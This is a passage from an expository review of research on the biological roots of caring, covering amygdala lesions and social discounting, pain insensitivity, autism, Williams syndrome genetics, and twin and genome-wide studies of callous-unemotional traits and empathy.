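v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount shared, N is the distance, V is what the person would share at distance zero, and k is how quickly generosity falls with distance. In an invented example where V is 100 rand and k is 0.02, someone at distance 50 gets 50 rand. If k is 0.1, the same person gets about 17.

Four of the five women had a normal V but a k above the comparison group's range, meaning they were as generous to close friends as the comparison group was, but gave much less to people they were less close to. The fifth shared almost nothing with anybody, including her best friend. The women did not differ from the comparison group in empathy, personality or the size of their social networks.

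The results of the two games seem to conflict, because the partner in the trust game is a stranger, and most of the women gave little to strangers in the sharing game. In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher suggests that the basolateral amygdala helps people weigh their own interests against those of others, using what they know about the situation, and that without it they fall back on simple defaults. In the trust game, the default is to assume that people are trustworthy, perhaps a childhood belief that experience no longer corrects. In moral dilemmas, it is never to harm anyone. When dividing money, it is to keep it unless the other person is very close to them.

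This may be right, but Kalenscher and colleagues chose the default for each game after seeing how the women played it. A theory that allows either trust or selfishness as the default could also have fitted the opposite results. A better test would be to predict the default in a new game beforehand.

In November 2025, Kalenscher and van Honk began a new game with women who have amygdala damage. The women squeezed a handle, and a harder squeeze earned more money for a person at a given social distance, so they didn't have to divide a sum between themselves and someone else. People without amygdala damage squeeze much harder for loved ones than for strangers, but these women squeezed equally hard for both. The result fits the idea that they have difficulty weighing themselves against others. The simpler claim that they ignore social distance doesn't fit, because in the sharing game they responded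 to it more strongly than the comparison group did.

With only five women, it is hard to conclude more than that the damage changed when and towards whom they are generous. They still care about other people. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) reports that generosity falls similarly steeply with social distance in highly psychopathic adults, but the South African women do not otherwise resemble those adults. Van Honk calls the women kind and sweet by nature. When he and Kalenscher visited Maria, one of the women, she was looking after two orphaned children who were apparently unrelated to her.

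### Sharing a pain one has never felt

Brain scans give some support to the idea that people feel others' pain by reusing their response to their own. In an influential experiment that Lockwood (2016) reviews in *The anatomy of empathy*, volunteers in a scanner sometimes received a painful stimulus and sometimes saw a signal that their partner, in the same room, was receiving one. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. Regions that register where and how strongly something hurts responded mainly to the volunteers' own pain. Millidge's idea of a shared code for one's own pain and other people's predicts this kind of overlap.

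People with congenital insensitivity to pain can break a bone or burn a hand without feeling pain, usually because a mutation affects the nerves that carry pain signals. They are a hard case for the idea that compassion for someone in pain has to draw on memories of one's own pain. If that were right, they should have very little such compassion.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the French neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied how people born unable to feel pain judge pain in others. These people rated the painfulness of injuries described in words much as a comparison group did, and they were about as good at seeing pain in faces. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower on average, their ratings varied more from person to person, and they felt less upset. Among them, those with more emotional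 empathy in general gave higher ratings, a link that Danziger's team did not find in the comparison group.

So never having felt pain seems to have a fairly specific effect. Someone who has never felt a burn may not know how bad it is, and will underestimate it when the victim gives no sign. Most of the difference disappears when they can see the victim's face. Similarly, someone who has never been seasick may, out of ignorance rather than indifference, not think to offer help on a rough crossing until a friend turns green.

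Danziger's team then scanned people with the condition in a 2009 study. According to the review *Walking a fine line*, seeing other people in pain activated the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex in those who had never felt pain, as it did in everybody else. Among those who had never felt pain, people with higher scores for emotional empathy also had stronger responses in the vmPFC and other parts of the cingulate cortex. Similarly, according to *Pain suffering and the self*, people born without a limb respond to pictures of injuries to that limb in regions associated with emotional empathy, which suggests that the response comes from inference rather than from matching the injury to a part of their own body.

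This could mean either that shared feeling never depended on one's own pain or that these people found another route to it. People with congenital insensitivity also used additional prefrontal regions, so they may have worked out deliberately what others feel automatically, and their brains had a lifetime to adjust. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* favours the second possibility. It reports that when hypnosis dulled volunteers' own pain, their brains responded less to the pain of others. Since a hypnotic session leaves no time for the brain to reorganise, this is better evidence that people who can feel pain use it to some extent when responding to the pain of others.

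*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* reports an experiment in which a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people made painful stimuli there hurt less. Their empathy for people with injured right hands did not fall relative to their empathy for people with injured left hands, either in their own ratings or in their brain responses. So when people empathize with someone in pain, they probably don't reuse the sensation in a particular part of the body. They could still reuse something more general, such as how unpleasant an experience is.

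A modest version of Millidge's theory would survive if people can generalise from other kinds of unpleasant experience, since people with congenital insensitivity to pain still feel fear, grief, nausea and embarrassment. Byrnes's theory also survives, because his learned predictors could train on any kind of distress. The evidence does rule out the stronger claim that people must have felt a particular kind of suffering to care about it in others. Some of the brain processes behind caring may not reuse those for one's own experiences at all. Lockwood describes an experiment in which one fold of the anterior cingulate cortex tracked how worthwhile a reward was for someone else but did not respond to the participant's own rewards.

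### Trouble reading others and trouble caring

Autism is much more common than either of these conditions, and people more often mistake it for a lack of caring. Autistic people may miss hints, respond in unexpected ways to someone who is upset, or fail to offer comfort, so questionnaires about such behaviour can make them look similar to people with callous-unemotional traits.

The similarity between autism and callous-unemotional traits is mostly superficial. *Examining the Genetic and Environmental Associations between Autistic Social and Communication Deficits* (O'Nions, Tick and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments in which autistic children had difficulty working out what others thought or intended but seemed to respond normally to their distress. Children with callous-unemotional traits showed the reverse pattern. An autistic child may fail to comfort a friend because she hasn't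 realised the friend is sad, whereas a callous child may realise it but not care.

Some autistic people do not readily share others' feelings, and part of the reason may be alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings that is considerably more common among autistic people than in the general population. In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia but not autism*, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful shocks. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the left anterior insula. Once the researchers accounted for alexithymia, autism made no difference to the response. It makes sense that people who are unsure what they feel would be slow to share what someone else feels. But a weak insula response does not show that a person cares less,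 since someone may help a friend without being able to name the emotion that prompted them.

In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, objects to assuming that the trouble lies with the autistic person. He calls it a "double empathy problem" because people with very different experiences find it hard to understand each other, and non-autistic people misread autistic people too. But if non-autistic people are the majority and design the tests, only autistic people's mistakes will show up as a deficit.

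Evidence for this is mixed. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had people pass a story along a chain, and the story lost details faster in chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people than in chains of either group alone. In a larger 2025 study by many of the same researchers, the three kinds of chain did equally well. The second result does not support the idea that mixed groups communicate worse, but it gives no reason to think autistic people are poor at passing on what others tell them. Milton's objection is still a good reason to be cautious about tests in which autistic people must interpret the faces and conversations of non-autistic actors.

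O'Nions and colleagues studied whether callous-unemotional traits and autistic social and communication difficulties have the same causes. Parents of 5,630 pairs of British twins rated them for callous-unemotional traits at age seven and for the autistic difficulties at about age eight. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If one twin's callousness predicts the other twin's social difficulties better in identical pairs than in fraternal ones, some genetic influences probably affect both traits.

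Callous-unemotional traits share a small part of their genetic influences with difficulties in social interaction and communication. Among identical twin boys, callousness in one twin correlated at 0.24 with difficulties in social interaction in the other, compared with 0.07 among fraternal twin boys. Researchers used such comparisons to estimate genetic correlations, which are 0 if two traits have entirely separate genetic influences and 1 if the influences are the same. Callous-unemotional traits had a genetic correlation of 0.31 with difficulties in social interaction and 0.23 with difficulties in communication. About 74 percent of the heritability of callous-unemotional traits was specific to them, and 26 percent was common to all three traits.

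The measure of callousness was crude, with only eight questions whose answers were not very consistent with one another. The same parents also rated both traits, so a parent who was generally critical of a child would make the traits look more closely related than they are. When the researchers used teachers' ratings of callousness instead, the share of its heritability common to both traits dropped from 26 to 15 percent, so the true overlap may be even smaller.

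Most inherited differences that make it harder for a child to read other people seem not to make the child callous as well, which is mildly reassuring about how easily caring can be disrupted. But the study covers ordinary variation in the population, so it provides little evidence about rare mutations with large effects.

### Small samples and long adaptation

The cases have enough in common to set side by side:

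| Group | What changed | When | What stayed intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.M. | Nearly all of both amygdalae | Probably very early in life | Concern for friends and strangers; panic triggered from inside the body |
| South African women | Basolateral amygdala on both sides | Gradually; starting age unclear | Fear; reluctance to harm; generosity to close friends in four of five |
| People with congenital insensitivity to pain | Their own sense of pain | From birth | Recognising pain in faces; brain responses to others' pain |
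| Autistic people | Ease of reading others' thoughts and intentions | From early in life | In most studies of children, a response to others' distress |

The first three rows rest on very few people. They cover the German twins, S.M. and a handful of South African women who were studied repeatedly, so agreement among the South African studies is not replication in new patients. The South African researchers also excluded people with other psychiatric problems, epilepsy or substance abuse, and chose only women, partly to make the group comparable with S.M. This was sensible for studying the effects of the lesion, but it would also have removed anyone in whom amygdala damage had led to serious antisocial behaviour. Fourie mentions reports of paranoia and aggression in other patients with the disease. The women are therefore good evidence that a person can care about others without a basolateral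 amygdala, but it is hard to estimate from such a selected group how often people with this damage do.

A brain that develops without some ability may compensate by recruiting other regions, as the extra prefrontal activity in people who cannot feel pain might indicate. In that case, someone who lost the ability suddenly at forty could fare worse than someone born without it. But early loss can also do more damage. S.M., whose amygdalae failed very early, does not recognise fearful faces unless someone directs her to the eyes, while people who lose theirs later in life usually recognise them without help. The amygdala may be needed to acquire the habit of looking at the eyes but not to keep it.

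If caring worked like recognising fear, S.M. should have been among the people most likely to grow up uncaring. She did not, which suggests either that her caring never depended much on the amygdala or that she had other ways to acquire it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing the same tissue at different ages and following what happens, but only in animals.

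## Williams syndrome

People who lack fear or pain mostly still care about others. Children and adults with Williams syndrome are drawn to other people more strongly than usual, and they are remarkably friendly, especially to strangers. The syndrome's genetic cause is much clearer than that of psychopathy, so researchers know what changed and that the change was there from conception.

### A missing stretch of chromosome 7

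Most people have two copies of chromosome 7, one from each parent. In people with Williams syndrome, one copy lacks about 1.5 million DNA letters at a position called 7q11.23. *WBSCR Locus*, a review of research on the region, reports that 95 percent of patients lose the same 24 genes and 4 percent lose two more. The other copy still has all of these genes, so cells can make the corresponding proteins, though usually in smaller amounts.

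The deletion happens by accident when eggs or sperm form. Similar DNA sequences sit on both sides of the region, so two chromosomes sometimes line up wrongly and swap unequal pieces. This can leave one chromosome without the region and another with two copies of it. Estimates of the syndrome's frequency range from 1 in 7,500 births to 1 in 20,000.

One of the lost genes makes elastin, which lets large blood vessels stretch, and losing this gene often leads to a narrowed aorta. In *Defining the social phenotype in Williams syndrome* (2008), Järvinen-Pasley, Bellugi and colleagues also describe a characteristic face with a broad forehead, full cheeks and a wide mouth, along with sensitivity to certain sounds and premature ageing. In their sample of more than 100 people, IQ averaged 56 and ranged from 40 to 90. Adults tend to talk fluently and recognise faces well, but have great trouble copying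 a drawing or a pattern of blocks.

The deletion affects only about one in a thousand of a person's genes, and leaves one copy of each. But it alters the heart, the face and the intellect as well as social behaviour, so it changes much more than one innate drive.

### Drawn to strangers

Jones and colleagues (2000) asked the parents of 75 adolescents and young adults how readily their children approached familiar and unfamiliar people, how eager they were to please, and how much empathy they showed. Twenty of the children had Williams syndrome, 20 had autism, 20 had Down syndrome and 15 had no condition. Parents rated the Williams group as the most sociable and the autism group as the least.

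The Down syndrome group is a useful comparison because its overall intellectual level is similar to the Williams group's. Parents rated its members as more inclined to approach others than typical participants, but less inclined than those with Williams syndrome. Something that accompanies intellectual disability may therefore explain part of the friendliness in Williams syndrome, but probably not all of it.

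Parents may also exaggerate a trait the syndrome is well known for, so direct observation matters. In one task, researchers put an attractive toy behind a clear plastic barrier to see how toddlers handled frustration. Many typical toddlers grabbed at the barrier. Many of those with Williams syndrome ignored the toy and smiled at the experimenter or gazed into her eyes, so the researchers couldn't collect usable data from them. In another study, eight young children with the syndrome made more eye contact when playing with an unfamiliar adult than with their own parent. Eight children with Down syndrome showed no clear preference.

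The tendency appears early and seems to last. *Everybody in the world is my friend* (2004) reports higher sociability even among very young children with the syndrome. Järvinen-Pasley and colleagues have since used the same questionnaire with more than 200 people aged 1 to 52 and found consistent results.

Adults with the syndrome also judge strangers more favourably. Researchers showed photographs of unfamiliar faces to 26 people with Williams syndrome and two comparison groups of 26, one of the same age and one of the same mental age. The Williams group was more willing to approach the people whom others had judged approachable. They were also more willing to approach those judged least approachable, but a later study did not replicate this. There is therefore better evidence that people with the syndrome are strongly attracted to friendly-looking strangers than that they see everyone as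 safe.

### From friendliness to helping

Enjoying people's company is different from caring about their welfare. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which an adult pretended to have hurt a knee. Children with Williams syndrome comforted the adult more than typical children or children with Down syndrome did. When the adult spilled some beads, all three groups helped to pick them up. But children with Williams syndrome helped less than typical children when the adult asked for help folding a toy tunnel, perhaps because they lacked the spatial skills the task required.

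Foti and colleagues then tested whether the warmth extends to sharing. Their 17 participants with Williams syndrome were 22 years old on average but had a mental age of about six, so the comparison group was 20 typical six-year-olds. Each person received six candies and could put some in a box for a child they never met. On this first trial the two groups gave similar amounts.

Each participant then watched an adult play the game twice, giving away five candies one time and a single candy the other, and chose how many to give after each demonstration. The typical children gave less than they had at first, whichever example they had seen. The Williams group gave more, even after watching the adult give only one. Across all the trials, participants in the Williams group typically gave three candies, compared with two in the other group.

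Foti and colleagues conclude that social motivation is enough to produce generous sharing. But the Williams group became more generous even after the adult set a selfish example, so they were not copying the adult. They may have been responding to the adult's attention to the game. The first trial is the better test of concern for an absent child, and on that trial they were no more generous than six-year-olds.

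In a second game, 14 people with Williams syndrome and 17 typical children could accept a division of candies between themselves and a puppet, or reject it so that neither got any. Both groups usually accepted four candies for themselves and one for the puppet. They rejected one for themselves and four for the puppet more often than an equal division, though Foti and colleagues had expected the Williams group to accept it because that was the generous choice.

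People with Williams syndrome apparently do not put others' interests above their own in general. Their extra kindness is clearest when someone in front of them is visibly in need. This suggests that much of the difference is in how strongly they respond to people who are present. But the groups were small, and adults may not feel very generous toward a puppet.

### An extra copy of the same region

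The same kind of accident that deletes the region can duplicate it, leaving a person with three copies of each gene in it. If extra copies made people less sociable, these people should be unusually unsociable. Many are anxious around others. *Children with 7q11.23 duplication syndrome* reports that 50.0 percent of the children it covers had social phobia and 29.0 percent had selective mutism, meaning that they do not speak in certain social settings although they can in others.

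Fearing strangers does not mean being indifferent to people, however. In The Transmitter's *Chromosome 7 segment gives clues to complex social behavior*, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis says that children with the duplication make good eye contact and interact with people they are comfortable with. *7q11.23 Microduplication Syndrome* confirms the high rate of anxiety disorders but describes these disorders as "not necessarily social", and some of its patients were socially disinhibited.

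Separation anxiety fits the idea of a volume control less well. *Duplication of GTF2I results in separation anxiety in mice and humans* (2012), by Mervis and her colleagues, reports the disorder in 30 percent of children aged 4 to 12 with the duplication (8 of 27, according to The Transmitter's *Cognition and behavior*). The study of social phobia above found it in only 12.9 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of children with Williams syndrome had it, about the same as in the general population.

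Mervis and her colleagues also changed the number of copies of one gene from the region, Gtf2i (GTF2I in humans), in mice. Pups with extra copies made more distress calls when separated from their mothers, but pups with one copy called about as much as pups with the usual two. In *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* (Martin, Iceberg and Allaf, 2017), mice missing one copy were unusually sociable, but mice with an extra copy were no less sociable than ordinary mice.

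| Measure | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: behaviour towards strangers | Eager approach | Typical | Social phobia in half of children studied |
| People: separation anxiety disorder in childhood | Under 5% | Under 5% | 13% to 30% |
| Mice: sociability, changing Gtf2i only | Raised | Typical | Typical |
| Mice: pups' distress calls, changing Gtf2i only | Typical | Typical | Raised |

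Gene dose therefore does not simply raise or lower social drive, and losing a copy seems to disturb partly different things than gaining one. The duplication also comes with other problems, including speech disorders in 82.3 percent of the children, and a child who struggles to speak has an extra reason to fear strangers.

### GTF2I

GTF2I, a gene whose protein controls the activity of other genes, is the best candidate for a cause of the unusual sociability. A few people have smaller deletions that leave both copies of GTF2I intact. According to *The sociability spectrum*, a review of deletions and duplications, they have the spatial difficulties and facial features of Williams syndrome but are not hypersocial.

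Such people are rare, and they differ from typical patients in other ways. The geneticist Lucy Osborne told The Transmitter that sparing GTF2I raises IQ by about 20 points on average. Someone with a higher IQ may be better at judging when to approach a stranger, so the gene could affect sociability indirectly.

Barak, Zhang and colleagues, in *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i, associated with Williams syndrome* (2019), removed only the gene Gtf2i from excitatory neurons in the forebrain of mice, the front part of the brain that includes the cortex. The mice became more sociable. They also had defects in myelin, the insulation that helps nerve fibres carry signals quickly, and their behaviour became more normal when the researchers corrected either the myelin or the conduction of signals. Post-mortem tissue from the frontal cortex of people with Williams syndrome showed similar defects.

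This is strong evidence that losing the gene can raise sociability in mice, but weaker evidence about people. The mice lost both copies in one class of cells, whereas people with Williams syndrome lose one copy in every cell. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* also reports that the dose of GTF2I explains only about 10 to 20 percent of the abnormal gene activity in stem cells from people with the deletion or duplication.

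In Byrnes's model, the cortex is in the part of the brain that learns. If Barak's result holds in people, a fault there could raise sociability even if the inborn social drives were normal. Osborne raises another possibility, that mice without the gene keep investigating a companion because they don't remember it. But the same mice took little interest in a new object, so poor memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

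More recent experiments separate sociability from empathy. In *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models*, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested mice missing one half or the other of the region. Each mouse watched another mouse receive electric shocks. Ordinary mice freeze with fear when they see this, and the mice with deletions froze about as much. They also groomed and touched a distressed companion no more than ordinary mice did, although earlier research had found that one of the deletions, which includes Gtf2i, makes mice more sociable.

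So and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome may seem more empathic because they are less inhibited around others, which agrees with the results of the candy game. But So and colleagues tested only 5 to 15 mice per group, and no mouse had the complete deletion, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Dogs and oxytocin

Dogs may have undergone a similar change during domestication. *The sociability spectrum* describes evidence that selection acted on the dog version of the Williams region, and that variants in GTF2I and a neighbouring gene, GTF2IRD1, help explain why dogs seek more human contact than wolves. *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state* (Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2024) links these variants to differences in how DNA folds, which could change the activity of nearby genes.

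The idea is plausible but far from settled, and *Deference or sociability?* cites criticism of the genetic studies' design. Dogs and wolves differ at a great many places in the genome, so a variant that is common in dogs will tend to accompany friendliness whether or not it causes it. Mouse experiments also cast some doubt on the neighbouring gene. In *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues (2023) restored that gene in mice with a Williams-like deletion. This improved the mice's performance on some movement and sensory tasks but did not change their raised sociability.

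The evidence on oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, is weaker. Dai, Carter and colleagues (2012) found abnormal regulation of oxytocin and the related hormone vasopressin in people with Williams syndrome. But Haas and Smith (2015), in *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome*, note a lack of evidence that any of the missing genes acts directly on either hormone. They propose that chemical marks on DNA make the oxytocin receptor gene more active, but call their findings preliminary. Research on variants of that gene in the general population has also been troubled. Unusually frequent social contact could also cause abnormal hormone levels.

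### A strong drive or a missing brake

Researchers disagree about how the deletion makes people so sociable. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes three models: a stronger drive for social contact, stronger emotional responses, and a lack of social fear. Other researchers emphasise weak inhibition by the frontal lobes, which makes it hard to suppress an ordinary wish to approach people.

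The missing-fear model has some support from brain scans, in which the amygdala's response to fearful faces varied with people's tendency to approach strangers. Duplication of the region also supports it, since an extra copy seems to increase fear more than it reduces affection. But people with Williams syndrome are not fearless in general, so if the model is right, they mainly lack fear of people. *Addressing fears of children with Williams syndrome* cites a study of 119 children and adolescents with the syndrome in which 53.8 percent had a specific phobia, most often of loud noises.

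A lack of fear alone cannot explain how the toddlers behaved in the barrier experiment, because a child who simply didn't fear the experimenter would still have wanted the toy. The toddlers seem to have found a face more rewarding than the toy. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* likewise suggests that other people's reactions are a strong reward for people with the syndrome.

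A wider change in attention and understanding probably also contributes. Infants with the syndrome stare at faces so intently that they may miss chances to follow another person's gaze to an object, one way children learn what others are thinking. Adults with the syndrome are only about as good at recognising emotions as typical people of the same mental age. *Affiliative behavior in Williams syndrome* (2010) reports that those who were worse at recognising them were more willing to approach strangers, though the evidence that one causes the other is preliminary.

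The most likely explanation is that a strong interest in people begins in infancy and neither fear nor good judgement develops enough to restrain it. In Byrnes's formula, almost everybody may register as a friend. But a small rise in the reward for social contact could look much the same, and current experiments cannot distinguish the two.

### Trusting the wrong people

Despite their friendliness, children with the syndrome often have trouble making and keeping friends of their own age, and tend to prefer adults. *Anxiety in Williams Syndrome* reports that many adults with the syndrome cannot maintain friendships and suffer from social isolation. Friendship requires taking turns, remembering what matters to the other person and noticing when they have had enough, and a strong wish for company does not provide these skills. People with the syndrome often talk at length without considering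 what the listener knows or wants to hear.

Approaching everyone is also dangerous. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* cites an experiment in which people with Williams syndrome chose to approach untrustworthy faces more often than others their age did. Their openness and limited understanding make them easier to exploit. *Explicit Oral Narrative Intervention for Students with Williams Syndrome* describes a higher risk of bullying and victimisation among people with developmental disorders who misread social situations.

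Caring can therefore go wrong without turning into indifference. Someone with Williams syndrome may readily comfort a stranger with a hurt knee, yet be unable to tell when a stranger is only pretending to need help. Typical people combine concern with caution, depending on who the other person is and how they have behaved. Williams syndrome seems to weaken this caution much more than it weakens concern. This mostly harms the person with the syndrome, but misplaced trust could also harm others if someone with the same disposition were responsible for their money or safety.

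## Twin and genome studies of callousness and kindness

The deletion behind Williams syndrome removes about two dozen genes at once. Most people's genomes differ from one another in much smaller ways, often by a single DNA letter at any one place. These ordinary differences are present from conception and are the closest thing in human research to small changes in the value generator. Twin studies estimate their combined effect on caring, and genome-wide studies try to identify which ones matter.

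### The twin method

Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share half as much of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike, the most likely reason is genetic.

Researchers use the size of that gap to divide the differences between people into three shares. Heritability, h², is the share associated with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², covers whatever else makes children in one family alike, such as their parents' habits. The non-shared environment, e², is the rest, including different friends, illness, luck and measurement error.

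In the simplest model, identical twins resemble each other because of all of h² and all of c². Fraternal twins resemble each other because of half of h² and all of c². Subtracting one correlation from the other leaves half of h², so doubling the difference gives the heritability:

h² = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

c² = identical-twin correlation − h²

e² = 1 − identical-twin correlation

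If identical twins correlate at 0.70 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.35, heritability is twice the difference, or 70 percent. The shared environment explains none of the variation, and the remaining 30 percent comes from other sources. If the fraternal twins correlated at 0.50 instead, heritability would be 40 percent and the shared environment would explain 30 percent.

The calculation assumes that families do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If identical twins had more friends in common, and those friends influenced how kind they were, the formula would count this influence as genetic. The calculation also assumes that parents do not resemble each other in the trait, because fraternal twins with similar parents share more than half of the relevant DNA. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, report that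 this is a minor problem for personality, because partners' personalities are only slightly correlated.

A further assumption is that the effects of genes add up. Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, give an example where the correlation is 0.80 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, and the formula yields an impossible heritability of 120 percent. In such cases, some genes probably have an effect only in combination, and researchers switch to a different model.

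Finally, the method treats genes and environment as independent. A child with an inherited taste for excitement may seek out reckless friends and become more callous in their company. The model counts the effect of those friends as genetic, as Schwaba and colleagues point out. High heritability therefore doesn't mean that genes act without experience.

### Callousness in twins

Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, analysed 8,958 twin pairs from the Twins Early Development Study in England and Wales. Mothers rated their children at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16 on seven items, including whether the child considered other people's feelings and felt guilty after doing something wrong.

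At any single age, heritability was between 49 and 66 percent. The researchers then used all four ratings to estimate each child's underlying starting level, and put its heritability at 76.5 percent. This figure is higher largely because each rating contains error, which counts as non-shared environment, and combining ratings removes some of that error.

They also estimated how quickly each child's callousness rose or fell over those nine years. Genes accounted for 43.6 percent of the differences in this rate, and the non-shared environment for 43.2 percent. Almost all the genetic influence on the rate was separate from the genetic influence on the baseline. So although a gene variant is present from conception, its effect on caring may not appear until years later.

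Takahashi and colleagues speculate that the genes that influence the baseline affect how strongly a child responds to other people, while those that influence later change affect planning and sensitivity to others' opinions. If so, some of the later change may be in how well teenagers hide a lack of concern.

Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, studied 5,092 pairs from the same project at age 16, using a longer questionnaire for parents. The total score correlated at 0.82 in identical twins and 0.47 in fraternal twins, which by the formula gives a heritability of 70 percent. The general factor common to the whole questionnaire had a heritability of 58 percent, and the shared environment accounted for another 26 percent. They found that 78 percent of the genetic influence on being unemotional was separate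 from the genetic influence on being callous or uncaring. A teenager who hides their feelings may still care about other people, so a scale that combines unemotional and uncaring traits is an imperfect measure of concern.

These two studies share so many participants that they cannot count as independent confirmation. Reviews that Takahashi and colleagues cite put the heritability of callous-unemotional traits in young people between 36 and 78 percent.

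Findings in young children are more mixed. Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, had preschool teachers rate 1,189 Swedish five-year-olds. Among boys, callous-unemotional traits correlated at 0.72 in identical twins and 0.66 in fraternal twins, so identical twins' extra shared DNA made little difference. Across both sexes, they attributed 25 percent of the differences in these traits to genes and 48 percent to the shared environment. Impulsiveness was 74 percent heritable.

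The family may matter more at five than at fifteen. Or a teacher who rates both twins may tend to see them as similar, which would look like an effect of the shared environment. But other studies don't show the shared environment's influence declining steadily with age. Tuvblad and colleagues list an analysis of the British twins in which genes accounted for 78 percent of the differences in whether boys were persistently callous between ages 7 and 12. For girls, the estimates were zero for genes and 75 percent for the shared environment, though the genetic share could have been as high as 57 percent within the margin of error.

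Some of these studies looked only at very callous children, which helps distinguish between the robust and fragile hypotheses. If severe callousness had its own genetic cause, such as a variant that disables a compassion circuit, its heritability could differ greatly from that of ordinary variation. Among British seven-year-olds, the heritability of scoring very high on callousness was 67 percent. Viding and colleagues estimated 64 percent across the whole range, using teachers' ratings of children from the same project. The similarity suggests that very callous children are at the far end of ordinary variation, though different genes could produce similar heritabilities.

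Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. According to Takahashi and colleagues, children whose biological parents were antisocial had a higher risk of callous-unemotional traits even when they were adopted at or soon after birth. Warm adoptive parents who consistently rewarded good behaviour reduced this risk. An innate change that makes a child less inclined to care may therefore have a smaller effect in such a home.

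Studies disagree about whether parenting explains why one twin becomes more callous than the other. In one study of identical twins, the twin who received harsher treatment tended to be more callous. But a study that followed twins over time, and took their earlier callousness into account, found no effect of harsh parenting. The first result may arise because parents are harsher to a child who is already callous.

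### Kindness in twins

Twin studies of kindness also find genetic influence. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin followed British twins from age two to seven and found that prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and helping, became more heritable over those years, while the influence of the shared environment fell. Among adults, the standard personality trait closest to kindness is agreeableness, which includes compassion, respect and trust. Schwaba and colleagues put the heritability of personality traits in general at 30 to 60 percent, and report that growing up in the same household typically does not make people more alike in personality.

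Heritability estimates are lower for empathy. Warrier, Toro and colleagues (2018) report in *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* that genes explain about a third of the differences between people. Lior Abramson and colleagues pooled twin studies and found that affective empathy was more heritable than cognitive empathy. Byrnes's model would lead us to expect this, because it ties shared feeling more closely to innate drives. However, the gap could also arise because questionnaires tend to measure the two kinds of empathy in different ways.

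Economists have had twins play games for money, including the trust game and the ultimatum game, in which a player who rejects an unfair offer gets nothing. Identical twins made more similar choices than fraternal twins. Games avoid relying on people who describe themselves as kinder than they are, but a single choice is a noisy measure of character, and in twin studies that noise counts as non-shared environment. Someone may also reject an unfair offer out of pride, so these games measure kindness only indirectly.

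### Searching the genome

Twin studies infer the influence of genes without examining any DNA. Researchers first tried to identify the genes involved by testing a few that seemed biologically promising, but most of the links they reported did not appear when others repeated the work. In a genome-wide association study, researchers instead test hundreds of thousands or millions of common single-letter DNA differences, called SNPs, one at a time. With so many tests, some will show a link by chance, so researchers accept a link only if chance alone would produce one that strong fewer than 5 times in 100 million.

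Viding and colleagues took one child from each of 2,930 twin pairs and tested about 1.7 million SNPs against teachers' ratings of callousness. None reached genome-wide significance. The sample was too small to detect weak effects, but it would probably have revealed any common SNP that explained more than about 1.3 percent of the differences between children in these ratings.

They then estimated the combined effect of all the common SNPs, known as SNP heritability. This method compares every child with every other, more than four million pairs in this sample. Unrelated people share slightly different amounts of DNA by chance. If the pairs who share more are also more alike in callousness, common variants must be contributing. The estimate was 7 percent, not distinguishable from zero, while the twin method gave 64 percent for the same measure in the same group of families.

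Warrier and colleagues studied 46,861 customers of the genetics company 23andMe, who answered a questionnaire on cognitive and affective empathy scored from 0 to 80. SNP heritability was 11 percent, and again no single variant reached the threshold for significance. After a correction for the tendency of the strongest results to be overestimates, the leading variants each explained between 0.0006 and 0.016 percent of the differences in scores between people. If half of all copies of the gene carried the strongest variant, each copy of it would shift a person's score by only about a quarter of a point.

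Genome-wide studies of children's empathy have also found no individually significant genetic variants. Woodbury-Smith, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide association study of emotional empathy in children*, tested 4,780 eight-year-olds but measured how well the children recognised emotions, which is closer to cognitive empathy than to concern.

Larger samples have helped genetic studies of antisocial behaviour find more signals. Tielbeek, Medland and colleagues (2012), in *Unraveling the Genetic Etiology of Adult Antisocial Behavior*, found no significant variant among 4,816 adults. In 2022 Tielbeek and a larger consortium, using a sample many times the size, reported a significant signal in the gene FOXP2. Schwaba and colleagues link variants in and around FOXP2 to four of the five main personality traits, so the gene is hardly specific to antisocial behaviour. *The Genetic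 and Neural Substrates of Externalizing Behavior* combined related traits to reach an effective sample of 523,150 people, and found 50 separate signals for disruptive behaviour.

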